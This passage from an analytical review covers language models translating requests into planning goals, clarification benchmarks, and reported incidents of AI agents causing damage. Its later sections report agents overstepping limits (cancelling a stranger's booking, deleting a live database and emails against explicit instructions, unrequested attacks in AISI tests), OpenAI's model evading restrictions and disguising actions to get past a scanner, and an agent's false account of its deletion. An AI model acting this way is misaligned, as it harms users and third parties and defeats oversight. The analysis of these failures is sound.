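The six models together made 18 false positives, in which they wrote a goal for an inexpressible request, and 9 false negatives, in which they rejected a translatable one. Balyo and colleagues attribute some failures to ambiguous language and others to the models' difficulty with domain details, but they don't count the two separately. One request, for "an army of 5 tanks", was deliberately ambiguous, and the correct response was to reject it. Another, which they classed as translatable, asks player 1 to build a rocket launcher and a radar, then describes the aim as producing a pulse tank. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the launcher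 and the radar are part of the goal.

These results are good evidence that current models can express a stated goal in PDDL, but much weaker evidence that they can supply unstated facts. Many of the competition goals list every required detail, down to which cocktail goes in which glass. The prompt also contains instructions to keep goals succinct and use as few predicates as necessary. A model that followed them in the disk example would write only {space-free}.

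The expert who reviewed the answers could judge whether a goal matched the words of a request, but the people who wrote the requests didn't review the resulting plans. A bad plan may also have done them little harm, since a tester who wants to eliminate a bot can usually restart the game. All three researchers work for Filuta AI, which applies planning to game testing, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. An independent test with users' own files would be more informative about the problem in the disk example.

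### Goals that run and goals that match

A planner can find a plan for the wrong goal as easily as for the right one, so finding a plan doesn't show that the goal is right. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of text descriptions and PDDL problems that tests whether the problems a model writes match the intended ones. On its test set, a PDDL parser could read 96.1% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% matched the reference problem.

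The comparison has to allow for different ways of writing the same problem. If there are only two blocks, for example, putting block a on block b guarantees that nothing is on top of a, whether or not the goal includes that fact. Zuo and colleagues therefore add to each goal every fact that is true in all the reachable states that satisfy it. They then turn both problems into graphs and check whether the graphs have the same structure.

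In the disk example, {space-free} allows final states without the report and {space-free, report-present} does not, so they are different goals under this test. If the benchmark's author chose either one as the reference, a model that wrote the other would be marked wrong.

GPT-4o scored low partly because it often declared object types that the domain didn't use. Its accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error. Scores have also risen since then. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested four newer models on 300 problems from the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the reference on 79.7% of them at the first attempt. They found that 58 of the problems had descriptions that contradicted their references. Sonnet matched 239 of the other 242, which a model could fairly be expected to match.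 The smallest open model they tested, Qwen3-Coder 30B, matched only 15.2% of the full set.

When asked to review their own translations, the four models corrected 159 wrong planning problems but spoiled 254 correct ones. Vaccarino and colleagues obtained better results with fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects in the text and in the PDDL, and accepted a revision only if it reduced the detected errors. Their method corrected 104 problems and spoiled 12. But they acknowledge that a missing goal condition can escape all such checks, because the incomplete problem still runs normally. The goal {space-free} would pass for this reason.

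In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) combined several checks with a second language-model call that compared the PDDL with the description. They gave the model up to three attempts and accepted a problem only if it passed every check. Even so, acceptance could differ substantially from agreement with the reference. They saw the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, especially on problems involving time and numerical quantities.

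These benchmarks mostly test whether a model preserves information it has received, and a model could score perfectly on all of them without guessing what a user forgot to mention. In Planetarium, templates generate both the descriptions and the reference problems. An abstract description such as "invert each individual stack" leaves the details to the model but still determines the answer. Rosa and colleagues also generated their AutoPlanBench descriptions from the reference problems. *PDDLCoder* (2026) makes models supply missing predicates, preconditions and effects, but it gives them the goals.

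### Recovering facts that the user left out

Sikes and Sreedharan tested this ability more directly by removing facts from a simulated user's goal and asking language models to name them. The models saw the incomplete goal, a plan the user believed would work, and the user's and agent's views of the problem. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all the hidden facts and no extra ones. The researchers also repeated the test after letting the models ask questions.

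| Domain | Gemma without questions | Gemma after questions | Qwen without questions | Qwen after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Gemma improved in every domain, though barely in Satellite, and Qwen hardly benefited outside Blocksworld. Another language model, which had access to the full goals, played the user. Its answers often stated the hidden facts outright, and some were wrong or misleading, so the test measures both the quality of the two models' questions and how they handled imperfect answers.

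After asking, the models also added unwanted facts more often. The share of answers with at least one extra fact rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. More information made the models add facts to the goal more often, and many of the additions were mistakes.

The test is unfavourable to language models because the hidden facts were random, so general knowledge about people gave no clue to them. A model could use such knowledge to infer that people want to keep their reports, but not that a user wants one particular block on another. The models tested, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, are also fairly small. A stronger model asked about ordinary household or office tasks might do much better.

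*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) studied such everyday guesses outside planning. It used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and checked which ones models met when the prompt left them out. The models often guessed correctly, but not consistently, and performance on unstated requirements was more likely to drop when a provider updated its model. A disk-cleaning agent might therefore protect reports for months and stop doing so after an update, although nobody had changed the user's request or the planner. Putting every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models followed long and complex instructions less well.

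### Plausible additions that backfire

The case for letting a language model add facts to a goal is strongest when the user has left them unstated as common sense. A model can at least infer that people value documents they have written. PDDL goals are short, so the software could also show the user the model's additions before the planner starts.

Adding a sensible fact to the goal can still lead to a poor plan. Suppose the model adds report-copied to protect the report, since many people would recommend a backup. The shortest plan for {space-free, report-copied} is B, so the agent still deletes the original.

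If a more cautious model added both report-present and cache-present to the goal, the planner would have no valid plan. Adding only report-present suits most users but is wrong for a user who must destroy personal data, and nothing in the instruction distinguishes the two cases.

The planner makes such mistakes more serious because it enforces the model's guesses as strictly as the user's own words. A translator could mark its guesses as soft goals, but it would then have to guess the penalties too. It could instead list its additions separately and ask the user to approve each one, which requires no penalties. The vocabulary can't express unsaved work, so a translator could only warn the user about it, much as Balyo's prompt asks models to explain why a request can't be expressed.

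### Knowing when to ask

Agents differ widely in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each on 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through. That could be too late in the disk example, where plan A destroys the report with its first action.

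The kind of missing information also matters. *AM-Bench* compared task descriptions that omitted the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint. It covered 48 tasks and 20 combinations of a model with a harness, the software that manages the model's context and tools. Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate how much a reply could have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same combination's average result on that task under full instructions.

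| Missing information | Successful runs | Estimated success if agents' questions had received full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Allowing questions raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when goals were missing, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs. When a constraint was missing, no run succeeded without questions, so the 3.2-point increase came entirely from runs in which agents asked. Since 76.5% of runs with full instructions succeeded, agents asked in only about 4% of the runs with a missing constraint, if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty.

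An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but one that knows the desired result can finish without noticing that a restriction is missing. "Free some disk space" makes the result clear but leaves out the restriction on deleting the report. The models that Balyo and colleagues tested were good at rejecting inexpressible requests, but the prompt warned them about such requests and the domain model showed which facts were available. An agent told only to free some disk space gets no such warning about the report.

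The harness also affects how often agents ask questions. Across the six kinds of incomplete or ambiguous instruction in *AM-Bench*, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. Developers may therefore be able to get agents to ask more often without changing the model.

More questions help only if the answers are useful. *LHAW* (2026) measures the improvement per question as well as how often agents ask, so it would identify an agent that only asks "is that all?" In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone wasn't enough in their experiments, because models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information.

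Their alternative is to train a model with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking good questions. They score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. "Do you need to keep the report?" should score well by that measure in the disk example. The reward for timing depends on labels that mark each training query as ambiguous or clear. A labeler could easily mark "free some disk space" as clear, because the sentence is understandable and doesn't mention the report.

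## What failures of autonomous agents show about incomplete instructions

Most agents that people now trust with their files are language models that choose each action themselves, rather than classical planners. No program tests their actions against a set of facts, so much of the analysis of goals as sets doesn't apply to them. It does apply when an agent achieves what the user asked for by a means that nobody ruled out. Other failures may look similar in news reports, but a longer list of facts might not have prevented them.

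In the disk example, the report can disappear in three ways:

- **Unstated limit:** the user asks for free space and doesn't mention the report, and the agent deletes it.
- **Disregarded limit:** the user says that the report must survive, and the agent deletes it anyway.
- **Mistaken facts:** the user says that the report must survive, and the agent clears the cache without knowing that the report is in the cache folder.

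A classical planner can lose the report if a limit is left unstated or its model of the world is wrong, but it can't disregard a limit in its goal, because a plan that leaves a goal fact false isn't valid. For a language model, the limit is one piece of text among many, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

### A place on the waiting list

The clearest public case of an unstated limit is in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. Bird describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that he set up to book popular classes at a gym in Australia. The agent found that the booking software didn't check users' permissions, so the agent could reserve classes months before they opened and cancel other members' places.

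The Australian broadcaster ABC later reported how the agent used this discovery. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the user was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent removed the member in first place. When the user told it to reverse this, it replied that it couldn't and that the member would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

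The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government cyber security agency, treated the case as a conflict between the request and the intention behind it. It used the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but go against what the user meant. In planning terms, the fact that the other member had a place on the list was true at the start but wasn't part of the goal. A constraint against changing other people's bookings would have ruled the action out. A default preference for preserving facts the goal doesn't mention would have counted against it, and so would Klassen and colleagues' measure of goals that other people can no longer reach.

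The user had little reason to write such a constraint. Gym members don't expect to be able to cancel a stranger's booking, so he probably didn't know that his agent could. Mechergui and Sreedharan blame this kind of false belief about an agent for most incomplete goals.

He had asked whether a move was possible, and the agent made one, so part of the failure was treating a question as an order. The gym's website also showed members how far ahead they could book, so an instruction to follow the gym's rules would have covered that limit without anyone listing facts.

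### Other candidates for an unstated limit

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a smaller, first-hand example from the limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. When many of its processes were stuck and every command hung, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing, and OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity.

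OpenAI doesn't mention any instruction about which processes to leave running, so the limit was probably unstated. The incident resembles plan A because stopping every process is a short way to deal with the stuck ones but also destroys the others' work.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which interrupted a service for customers. A senior employee cited by The Decoder said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon rejects this account. In a statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

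The two explanations are partly compatible. The deletion required both the agent's permissions and its choice to use them. But the case is an example of an unstated limit only if the engineers hadn't told the agent to leave the environment in place.

### Limits that users did state

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a software business community, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion violated a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. It also violated Lemkin's own instruction, reported in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), not to change any code without permission.

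A similar failure affected Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* (2026) reports that she asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, but that it began deleting them. AI Digests' *OpenClaw Wiped a Security Researcher's Inbox After She Told It No* (2026) quotes part of her instruction as "Don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for days on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's working memory, and AI Digests links the failure to this compression.

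If that explanation is right, her limit had dropped out of the text the agent was working from, so the agent didn't weigh the limit and reject it. OpenAI found a related weakness in its own models, which retained instructions less well over long runs. It trained the long-running model to retain them better, and reports that the model then stayed within its instructions for longer.

Forgetting doesn't explain every case. OpenAI gave the same model a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Technical restrictions blocked its access to the outside world, but it spent an hour finding a way around them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but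 other participants had already seen the method and used it.

A richer goal language could have helped with part of this, because the model had two conflicting instructions. Weld and Etzioni's planner ranks its constraints against the user's request in advance, and OpenAI could have specified that its own instruction took priority. But the model had already run into the same limit twice, in that instruction and in the technical restrictions, and a priority rule would have been a third version of it.

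Another of OpenAI's examples makes forgetting even less plausible. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. It then disguised what it was doing, and wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

### Mistakes about what an action does

Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes a developer who gave the coding agent Claude Code 11 repair tasks. The agent completed 10. The last was to rebuild a test copy of his files, where he could make changes without affecting the originals. The copy contained 614 folders that looked ordinary but were links to his live work. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with about 7,300 files that it was supposed to delete. It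 also damaged the local record of earlier versions, which he would otherwise have used to restore the live files.

Adding "keep the live files" to the instruction would probably have made no difference. The test copy existed to protect those files, and an agent that believed it was clearing only the copy would also have believed it was keeping the live files.

A less clear case involved William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes "by accident". He later recovered the files from an online backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Deleting a syllabus does nothing to correct page numbers, so a planner looking for a shortest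 plan to the stated goal would have no reason to include that step.

### Tests under controlled conditions

Researchers know what they told the agent in a test, but records of real incidents are incomplete. Several recent benchmarks give computer-using agents harmless requests in settings where carrying them out carelessly does damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for unintended behaviour, which it defines as goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome that departs from what the user wanted. It excludes cases where the agent merely lacks the skill for the task. The person judging a run must infer from the request what the user could reasonably expect.

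That definition covers violations of both explicit and implicit constraints. It suits a study of how much harm agents do, but a total score would combine the two kinds of violation. A developer would need to score them separately to know whether clearer instructions would help.

*SEAM* (2026) covers everyday hazards such as allergies, medication interactions and child safety. An agent can notice each hazard only by combining two harmless pieces of information, such as an allergy it read about on one screen and a meal it is ordering on another. To compare these cases with explicit instructions, *SEAM* moves a single sentence and leaves the environment unchanged, so a change in behaviour would be due to where the agent found the information rather than to a different task.

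*AM-Bench* provides the most direct measurement so far. On its tasks, leaving out a constraint cut agents' compliance with it by 73 percentage points, so they must have complied at least 73% of the time when the instructions included it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether agents attack targets they have no business attacking. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Everything took place in simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block dangerous cyber activity. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts independent findings about Astra with OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their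 authorised targets. The two sets of figures rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

One possible reason is that AISI's figures count only completed attacks, so a weaker model could be just as willing to attack and still have a lower figure. The tests may also have differed in how clearly they told the agent where to stop. "Unrequested" means that nobody asked for the attack, and "out-of-scope" means that the testers had set a limit. If the agents' instructions included that limit, Astra disregarded it in 29.2% of runs. If only the testers knew about it, Astra was never told where to stop. The percentages would be the same either way, though the two cases would call for different remedies.

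Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that in an earlier AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their cyber filters, which is why the programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective and explored routes its operators hadn't foreseen. Operators can't specifically prohibit a route they haven't foreseen, but a general rule to act only on the assigned target would have prevented these actions if the agent had obeyed it.

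### What a fuller instruction can change

A fuller instruction helps most when the user has left a limit unstated. The *AM-Bench* result suggests that agents follow many constraints once they know about them, and the user at the gym could have stated his constraint in a few words. He would still have had to think of it, so writing a complete instruction is as hard with language-model agents as with planners. Language-model agents do, however, accept general rules that a planner's vocabulary can't express, such as "don't make anyone else worse off". These rules are much shorter than a list of facts, but they leave the agent to judge what counts as a violation.

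A fuller instruction is not enough by itself when an agent disregards limits. Lemkin and Yue had both said what they wanted, and saying it at greater length might not have helped. Longer instructions could even make things worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models follow long and complex instructions less well, and an agent on a long run may forget some of what it has read. If a user adds 30 protections to cover everything she might have left unstated, the agent could disregard a few of them, possibly including the one about her report.

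Enforcement outside the model helps here. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. In planning terms, these measures change the set of actions A but not the goal. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whatever it has forgotten. Permissions are less reliable against an agent that looks for ways around them, as OpenAI's model did. Earlier models facing the same restrictions had given up on the public submission, but the restrictions were not enough to stop a more persistent model.

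OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint, and that can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. Stating a limit is still worthwhile even if the agent may ignore it, because a monitor of this kind can only check for violations of a constraint it has been given.

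Agents should guard against mistakes about facts by checking before an irreversible step. The developer's agent should have expected to remove about 7,300 files, but it removed roughly 55,550. A program that counted the files first and stopped at a large discrepancy would have prevented the loss, even with no information about the user's wishes.

### What incident reports cannot show

The gym case has been widely reported on very little evidence, and none of the following three sources adds an independent witness. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the case to 30 April 2026 and lists two reports, which are the user's own post and the ABC story about him. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) records the same event, with a summary labelled as AI-generated. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security writer Bruce Schneier presents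 the case as a real example of the kind of story he had long used as a hypothetical.

The accounts also differ on what happened. Bird's post mentions only that the agent could cancel other people's bookings, while ABC reports that it did. IBTimes UK reports that the user took first place on the list. But Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes a message in which the agent described removing one person ahead of him, which would have moved him from fourth to third.

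In many other incidents, the agent's instructions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent disregarded a limit or was never given one. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an agent access to his messages, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. To classify this failure, we would need to know whether he had told the agent when to send messages. Sometimes even the agent's involvement is in doubt. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, newspaper sources blame an AI agent for the loss of a finished season of a Swedish programme, while the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor".

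An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused a failure. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. It also wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, but he did. A language model can write a plausible but false account of why it acted, so the confession supports what the logs and Lemkin's posts show about the deletion, but little else.

An incident also cannot show what would have happened under a different instruction. The gym agent might have obeyed a rule about other people's bookings, or it might have treated the cancellation as a harmless test and gone ahead. Only repeated runs with and without the rule could settle this.

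The reports don't show how often such failures occur. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, including one for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The larger problem is that calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of uses. Among 10,000 uses of an agent, 188 failures would be nearly 2%, and among 100 million they would be about one in 500,000.

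The count of failures is uncertain too. People are more likely to publicise a deleted database than a missing temporary file, and some losses go unnoticed. Reports may also favour cases where an agent broke a clear order, since these make better stories than cases where the user never mentioned the file. Failures involving unstated limits could therefore be much more common than their share of the news suggests. To estimate the rate, a company that runs agents would have to sample ordinary sessions, including uneventful ones, and ask users whether they objected to anything the agent had changed.
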